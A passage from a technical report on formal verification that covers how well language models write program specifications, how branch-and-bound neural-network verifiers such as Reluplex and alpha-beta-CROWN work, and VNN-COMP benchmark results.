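| Faithful | 235 (26%) | 222 (25%) | 219 (24%) |
| Wrong | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Misled | 27 | 48 | 36 |
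| Weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Unclassified | 303 | 82 | 116 |
| Invalid syntax | 176 | 413 | 390 |

GPT-5.5, the strongest model, let 4% of the faulty programs pass, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4-mini, but the number of faithful specifications it wrote was barely higher. Some of its 303 unclassified specifications may be good, since it tends to write complicated ones that the researchers' tools couldn't assess. These rates also affect how far a pass can be trusted. Of the 156 programs that passed with specifications from GPT-5.4-mini, 83 were faulty, compared with 33 of 159 for GPT-5.5. Those shares would be lower in a collection with a smaller proportion of faulty programs.

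The overall rates also understate the danger, because Frama-C rarely proves anything about complicated programs. Of the 72 faulty programs without branches or loops, 29 passed with GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, 22 with DeepSeek's and 9 with GPT-5.5's. Of the 307 faulty programs with nested loops, no more than four passed with any model's specifications. A more powerful verifier would prove more of the faithful specifications for correct programs, and probably more of the misled ones for faulty programs.

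The combined number of weak and misled specifications is more certain than the number in each group. Wang, Chen and colleagues sorted the specifications automatically by running the faulty programs on test cases and recording which runs each specification accepted. Under the rule as printed, a specification that copied a faulty program exactly would count as weak, because it would accept every run. However, they also checked 150 specifications by hand and found 48 misled and 27 weak.

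A better prompting procedure helped a little. The model first interprets the requirement without seeing the code, then writes the full specification and revises it up to three times in response to the verifier's output. A judge model can end the process even when verification fails, so that the specification doesn't drift towards the code. The procedure raised the share of correct programs that passed from 18% to 24%, and the share of faulty programs with a faithful specification from 25% to 29%. For GPT-5.5, the revisions reduced the number of faithful specifications for faulty programs from 256 to 251.

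The main obstacle seems to be expressing the requirement in a form that Frama-C can prove, rather than understanding it. GPT-5.5 could usually tell whether a program met its requirement when it used HoarePrompt, which reasons through the code in ordinary language without a formal specification. On 557 of the programs, it accepted 87.5% of the correct ones and only 6.4% of the faulty ones. These verdicts come without a proof, so they can't replace verification where a rare error could kill someone.

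The programs average 33 lines, and contest problems state their requirements more precisely than most industrial documents. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning and gave the verifier 30 seconds per attempt. Stronger models released since then would probably score higher, but a pass would still be poor evidence if the specification might have come from the code.

### Noticing, wording and formalising

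Writing a property involves three jobs, which these studies cover very unevenly. For the wildfire detector, the jobs were noticing that the system might detect a weak fire but miss a stronger one, wording this as a requirement, and turning the requirement into an inequality about the classifier's scores.

Most of the evidence is about formalising requirements. Success rates range from 1% for the weakest model in the Rocq test to 89% for assertions about computer hardware, and the low rates are partly due to invalid syntax and the limits of provers. Current models can often produce a usable first draft from a clear requirement.

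There is much less evidence on wording, because most of the studies give the model the requirement. In the robot scenarios, 24 of the model's 55 requirements had the same meaning and scope as one of the researchers'. Another 21 had a similar intent but a different scope, for example because the model split one transport task into many small movements.

There is even less evidence on whether models can notice which properties matter. The 28 requirements the model missed are a bad sign, because it had a written description to work from. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, reports a more encouraging result. Their agent infers properties that a piece of code should have, then searches for inputs that violate them. It found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, widely used packages for numerical work, and developers have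 fixed several. The researchers checked the reports extensively by hand before sending them. A model can therefore notice useful properties of code, where names and documentation often reveal the purpose. None of these studies tested whether a model notices how a system such as an aircraft or a drug pump could injure someone.

### The missing test on neural networks

No published study appears to have tested how well language models write properties for neural network verifiers. The closest case is one of SpecVerify's nine systems, a small network with two inputs and two hidden layers, written as 251 lines of C. Claude formalised all four of the network's requirements, but neither SpecVerify nor the NASA tools could prove or disprove any of them.

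Results for ordinary programs may not carry over to neural networks. A language model can be misled by copying a formula from a program, but this should happen less often with a network, because its weights contain no readable formula. An agent could still run the network, see how it behaves, and revise the property until the verifier accepts it, which would be as circular as learning properties from the network under test.

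A formal property of a network also needs numbers that the wording of a requirement may not supply. "Never advise 'clear of conflict' when an intruder is ahead and closing" adequately describes property 3 of ACAS Xu, but the formula needs ranges for a distance, two angles and two speeds. Contest problems usually state such limits, so success on them is little evidence that a language model would choose sensible ones for an aircraft.

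An expert who approves the model's choices has to understand them. Cordeiro and colleagues note that users struggle to check whether a VNN-LIB specification is correct, so the expert would need a more readable language such as Vehicle. SpecVerify produces an intermediate document that people can review, but the experiment did not include that review. None of these studies measured how many of a model's errors an expert would catch.

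Approving examples might be easier than approving formulas. Yang and colleagues say that their method needs only a requirement, a list of inputs and outputs with their types, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. An aviation engineer could list encounters that property 3 should cover, and a program could check whether they fall within the property's ranges. A head-on intruder with a relative heading of −3.12 radians would fail this check, showing the engineer that the formula leaves out half of such encounters.

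## How checking can be made faster

An engineer who adds the missing half of the head-on encounters to property 3 has to run the verifier again. In 2017, Reluplex took 7.8 hours to prove the original version on 42 small networks, and most of the wildfire team's blur queries still time out after four hours. Researchers have tried to shorten verification time with better verifiers, networks that are easier to verify, and properties that involve fewer inputs.

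### Bounding and splitting

ReLU nodes make checking slow. Once a verifier fixes every node as on or off, the network is a single linear formula, which is easy to check. But the number of combinations can double with each node, so an ACAS Xu network with 300 nodes has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

The toy network, which computes y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) for inputs between 0 and 1, is small enough to show how verifiers avoid most of this work. Suppose the property is that y is never negative. *Bounding* means calculating a range that is certain to contain the output. The simplest way is to work out a range for each node in turn:

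```
x1 + x2 is between  0 and 2, so h1 is between 0 and 2
x1 − x2 is between −1 and 1, so h2 is between 0 and 1
y = h1 − h2 is between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2
```

This takes almost no time, but it doesn't prove the property, because the range includes negative numbers. The network never outputs −1. To do so, it would need h1 to be 0, which requires both inputs to be 0, and h2 to be 1, which requires x1 to be 1. Computing the two ranges separately ignores that both nodes depend on x1.

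The next step splits the problem by whether h2 is off or on. As in the earlier proof by hand, y is x1 + x2 when h2 is off (x1 ≤ x2) and 2 · x2 when it is on (x1 > x2). Neither can be negative, so the property holds. The case x1 > x2 works only because the calculation keeps the formulas in x1 and x2. If it kept only a separate range for each of h1 and h2, it would still allow h1 to be 0 while h2 is 1, and the lower bound would stay at −1.

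*Branch-and-bound* repeats these steps on larger networks. The verifier bounds the output over every input the property covers. If the bound doesn't show whether the property holds, the verifier splits the problem in two and bounds each part, continuing until it has proved every part or found a real counterexample. It can split on the state of a node, as above, or divide the range of an input. Dividing input ranges would never finish on the toy network, because y is 0 when both inputs are 0, and the bound for the part containing that point always stays slightly below 0.

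### Postponing the splits

*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) explains that general-purpose solvers had managed only networks with fewer than ten nodes because each ReLU added an either-or condition to the problem and the number of cases grew quickly.

Reluplex postpones splitting nodes into cases. It first looks for numbers that satisfy all the linear conditions and violate the property, without requiring each ReLU's output to match its input. On the toy network it might start with h1 = 0 and h2 = 1. It then repairs the mismatches one at a time, and splits a node only if repeated repairs don't work. Many nodes never need splitting, and Kuper and colleagues say this made it possible to verify networks about ten times larger than before.

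### Linear bounds and learned conflicts

The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026, relies on better bounds. Instead of a separate range for each node, it calculates linear formulas in the inputs that the node's value can't exceed or fall below. On the toy network, x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1. Over that interval, a ReLU never rises above the straight line between its end points, so h2 is at most (x1 − x2 + 1) / 2. This gives

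> y ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2 + 1) / 2 = 0.5 · x1 + 1.5 · x2 − 0.5.

The lowest value of this formula is −0.5, compared with −1 from separate ranges. Several lines can serve as the lower limit for a ReLU, and α,β-CROWN adjusts their slopes (the α in its name) to make the final bound as tight as possible. It also adjusts a second set of numbers (the β), which include the conditions from earlier splits in the bound. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can bound many parts of a problem at once.

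NeuralSAT, another verifier, adds conflict learning, a technique from general satisfiability solvers. Suppose it proves that no violation is possible when node 3 is on and node 7 is off. It records this combination and skips every later case that contains it. If 20 other nodes are undecided, one record can rule out about a million combinations. According to its developers, NeuralSAT also works without tuning, which would help engineers who aren't specialists in verification.

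### Discarding regions early

A linear bound that fails to prove a property everywhere may still prove it for many inputs. On the toy network, the bound 0.5 · x1 + 1.5 · x2 − 0.5 is at least 0 wherever x1 + 3 · x2 is at least 1. The remaining inputs all have x2 below 1/3, so the verifier can discard two-thirds of the input range. Bounding the rest again raises the lowest value from −0.5 to −0.25. Another round limits x2 to 1/7 and raises the lowest value to −0.125. The lowest value never reaches 0 this way, so the verifier still has to split h2, but on a large network these rounds can replace many splits.

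Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, added this technique to α,β-CROWN. It is cheap because it reuses formulas that the verifier has already calculated. In one example, recalculating every bound took 10 seconds for each part of the problem, while updating the bounds for a smaller region took 0.3 seconds. A more thorough version also uses the formulas to tighten the bounds of individual nodes directly. The table shows its effect on three VNN-COMP benchmarks:

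| Benchmark | Parts before | Parts after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 142.3 million | 5.3 million (−96%) | 115 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million (−79%) | 281 s | 169 s |
| Databases and video streaming (NN4Sys) | 4.4 million | 2.1 million (−52%) | 1,581 s | 2,846 s |

The time fell much less than the number of parts because each part takes longer to process. On NN4Sys the time rose, but the version that needs less computation reduced it to 1,166 seconds.

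In Kaulen and colleagues' report, the developers say the technique cut both problem size and running time by over 50% on stability proofs. The table shows a time saving of only 27%, but the saving was larger on a harder problem, a proof about another quadrotor controller. Without the technique, α,β-CROWN had not finished that proof after three days, while the thorough version finished in 22 hours after working through 1.1 billion parts. The gains on image classifiers are modest. For CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the number of proofs rose from 119 to 126, out of at most 168 possible.

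### What the verifiers solved in 2025

The VNN-COMP organisers ran all the tools on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Four of the seven teams, including the top two, chose a machine with a 24-gigabyte graphics processor. The time limits for each benchmark could total at most six hours, which allowed 20 seconds per query for safeNLP, 100 for CIFAR-100, 116 for ACAS Xu and 480 for traffic signs.

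These are the results for the regular track, under the scoring that allowed no tolerance for rounding:

| Place | Tool | Score | Queries solved, of 2,699 | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1,567 | 2,575 (95%) | 0 |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | 1,430 | 2,437 (90%) | 5 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,228 | 2,092 (78%) | 0 |
| 4 | CORA | 987 | 1,872 (69%) | 2 |
| 5 | NNV | 796 | 1,101 (41%) | 0 |
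| 6 | nnenum | 740 | 1,596 (59%) | 0 |
| 7 | SobolBox | 593 | 1,439 (53%) | 55 |

The 95% owes something to safeNLP, which supplied 1,080 of the queries. α,β-CROWN solved all of those, and 92% of the rest.

Checking ACAS Xu has become much faster since 2017, when Reluplex took about ten days and left five queries unanswered. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each solved all 186 queries in less than two minutes per query, though faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement.

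All 124 queries that defeated α,β-CROWN in the regular track involve image recognition. Its results on some of the benchmarks from both tracks show what makes a query hard:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Generator of road pictures (cGAN) | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
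| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |

The last three rows probably understate how well the verifier would do on ordinary images. Its own developers proposed these benchmarks and left out images for which a basic bounding method could already find a proof.

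NNV appeared to do better on CIFAR-100, reporting proofs for 190 of the 200 queries. It probably used a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. An engineer who needs certainty can't use such a method, however fast it is. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the same queries. When the organisers rescored the results and accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong, and its score on this benchmark fell from 100 to 0.

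### Faster search since then

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a way to speed up branch-and-bound by skipping some of the bound calculations. Ordinarily, a verifier fixes the state of one more node at each step and recalculates the bound. The bound usually improves as more nodes are fixed, so there is a depth at which the proof first succeeds. The new program tries depths of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on until the proof succeeds, then narrows down the range. If the proof first succeeds at depth 13, the program finds this depth in eight calculations instead of 13. Stopping at depth 16 would take fewer calculations, but every extra level would leave another case to prove.

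On 500 queries about digits and small photographs, the method reduced the average checking time by 17% to 30%, and by 44.7% at most. It depends on the bound improving steadily. The bound did so along at least 97% of the paths for four of the five networks, but only 72% for the fifth.

The 2026 competition also showed that people can now build a fast verifier quickly. Ladner and colleagues report that Vibecheck, which mostly combines known techniques and came second out of thirteen tools, took two months to create with Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. SuperSimple came ninth even though it only searches for a counterexample and then tries to prove the property with a single round of bounding, without ever splitting the problem. Some of the benchmarks must therefore contain many easy queries.

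### Networks that are easier to verify

Kuper and colleagues also recommended making networks easier to verify by using fewer nodes, narrower layers, simple activation functions, low-precision arithmetic, or several small networks in place of a large one. Later results support some of these suggestions better than others.

A smaller network is generally easier to verify, and developers might accept a loss of accuracy to get a proof. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved every query for VGGNet16, some of which change only one pixel, but failed on more than a third of those for transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. The number of nodes that could be either on or off for the inputs in question matters more. ReluSplitter, a program that generates benchmarks, increases this number without changing the function that the network computes,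 so two networks can behave identically and still differ in how hard they are to verify.

On the shape of a network, Kuper and colleagues observed in early experiments that many narrow layers were generally easier to verify than a few wide ones. Kaulen's image classifiers point the same way. The table gives the results for changes of up to 2 brightness levels, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query:

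| | Standard network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| Images labelled correctly | 83.5% | 85.4% |
| Images certified | 66.0% | 60.3% |
| Timeouts | 6.6% | 14.3% |

The wider network is slightly more accurate, but the verifier could certify fewer of its answers. The wider network also has more nodes in total, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shape. For networks trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, width made almost no difference, and only 1.3% of the queries timed out. Training for robustness may therefore help verification more than changing the network's shape, though it greatly reduces accuracy. Across all six classifiers, 2,994 queries timed out, using about 830 hours of computing without producing an answer.

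The advice about activation functions is now somewhat dated. In 2018, verification worked far better for ReLU than for smooth functions such as the sigmoid. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 91% of the power-grid queries, which involve sigmoids, sines and cosines. Transformers are still hard to verify. The transformer benchmark uses models with only two or three layers and replaces a standard normalisation step to make verification possible.

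The evidence that low precision makes verification easier is weaker. Nearly all the weights in the traffic-sign networks are 1 or −1. In 2025, α,β-CROWN was the only tool to solve any queries about these networks, and it found 43 counterexamples and no proofs. That may mean the networks aren't robust, in which case there was nothing to prove. The network with only binary weights was also less accurate on German signs, at 82% compared with 95% and 96% for the other two, although its input images were smaller.

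ACAS Xu's developers divided one network into 45 because of hardware limits, and each was easier to verify than a single large network would have been. But verifiers have trouble when one network's output determines which network runs next. Some database systems work this way. NN4Sys replaced one such set of networks with a single larger network that verifiers could handle, but a proof about the larger network doesn't apply to the original system.

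### Fewer and more meaningful inputs

A property can also be easier to check if it varies a few meaningful quantities instead of every pixel. In the cGAN benchmark, five numbers control the picture, one for the distance to the vehicle ahead and four for the surroundings. If a verifier divides the range of each number into ten, it has 100,000 parts to check, which is manageable. Dividing the range of every number in a small colour photograph into only two gives 2³⁰⁷² parts.

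Having few inputs makes some large networks verifiable. Three tools solved all 21 cGAN queries in 2025, although the networks have up to 68 million parameters. Six tools solved all 60 LinearizeNN queries, which concern an aircraft taxiing controller with four inputs. But queries with few inputs can still be slow to answer, as are the wildfire detector's blur queries, which also have only four.

The format of a query can remove this advantage. In MetaRoom, the images vary only through small camera movements, but the competition's version gives the verifier a separate range for each of 5,376 pixel values. These ranges allow many images that no camera movement would produce, so the verifier has to prove more than necessary and may return a counterexample that can't occur.

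This method saves computing time but requires more help from experts, who must choose the quantities and judge whether the generated pictures match what the camera will see.

### How far this is from large perception models

The vision transformers in VNN-COMP process 32-by-32-pixel pictures, and the queries change each pixel by at most one brightness level. ViT-Base, the smallest model in the paper that introduced vision transformers, has 12 layers and about 86 million parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the competition's versions. The object-detection benchmark is also scaled down from a well-known detector, YOLOv2. Its proposers replaced the detector's main part with a much smaller network and used 52-by-52-pixel pictures. α,β-CROWN still left 15% of the benchmark's queries unsolved.

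Verifiers can handle larger problems when finding faults than when proving properties. The 2025 benchmark with the largest input, from Collins Aerospace, has 1.2 million input values, about a fifth as many as a high-definition colour picture. Two tools found counterexamples for all six of its queries, so it provides no evidence that anyone could prove a true property at that size.

### Whether speed reduces the need for experts

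Faster verifiers make it easier for experts to correct the properties they write. In 2017, the queries that exposed the mistake in property 2 of ACAS Xu took 23 hours. Now that each one takes less than two minutes, an engineer could examine a counterexample, revise the property and test it again several times in a day.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) presents Oliva, a verifier designed to find counterexamples sooner. Classic branch-and-bound processes the parts of a problem in the order it creates them. Oliva starts with the parts most likely to contain a violation, which it estimates from how far the bound is below zero and how many splits have already narrowed the part down. When a property is true, Oliva still has to check every part, so it saves little time. Across 690 queries, it was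 up to 25 times faster than existing tools on handwritten digits and up to 80 times faster on small photographs. The gains were greatest for false properties, which experts most need to know about early.

With a faster verifier, experts could also check properties closer to what they originally meant. The engineers at Collins Aerospace wanted properties that hold for all inputs but verified them only around test points, and the wildfire team sometimes narrows a range when a query times out.

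Faster verification can create more work for experts. The wildfire detector's intensity queries produced 877 counterexamples, and an expert has to decide which matter. A verifier that handled ten times as many queries might return thousands more.

A counterexample can reveal a problem with a property only if the network violates that property. If a property is too weak, the verifier proves it and returns no counterexample for the expert to examine. For example, a network that gives patients almost no vancomycin would pass its safety check however fast the verifier ran. Branch-and-bound and the improvements to it only check a property that somebody has already written as a formula.
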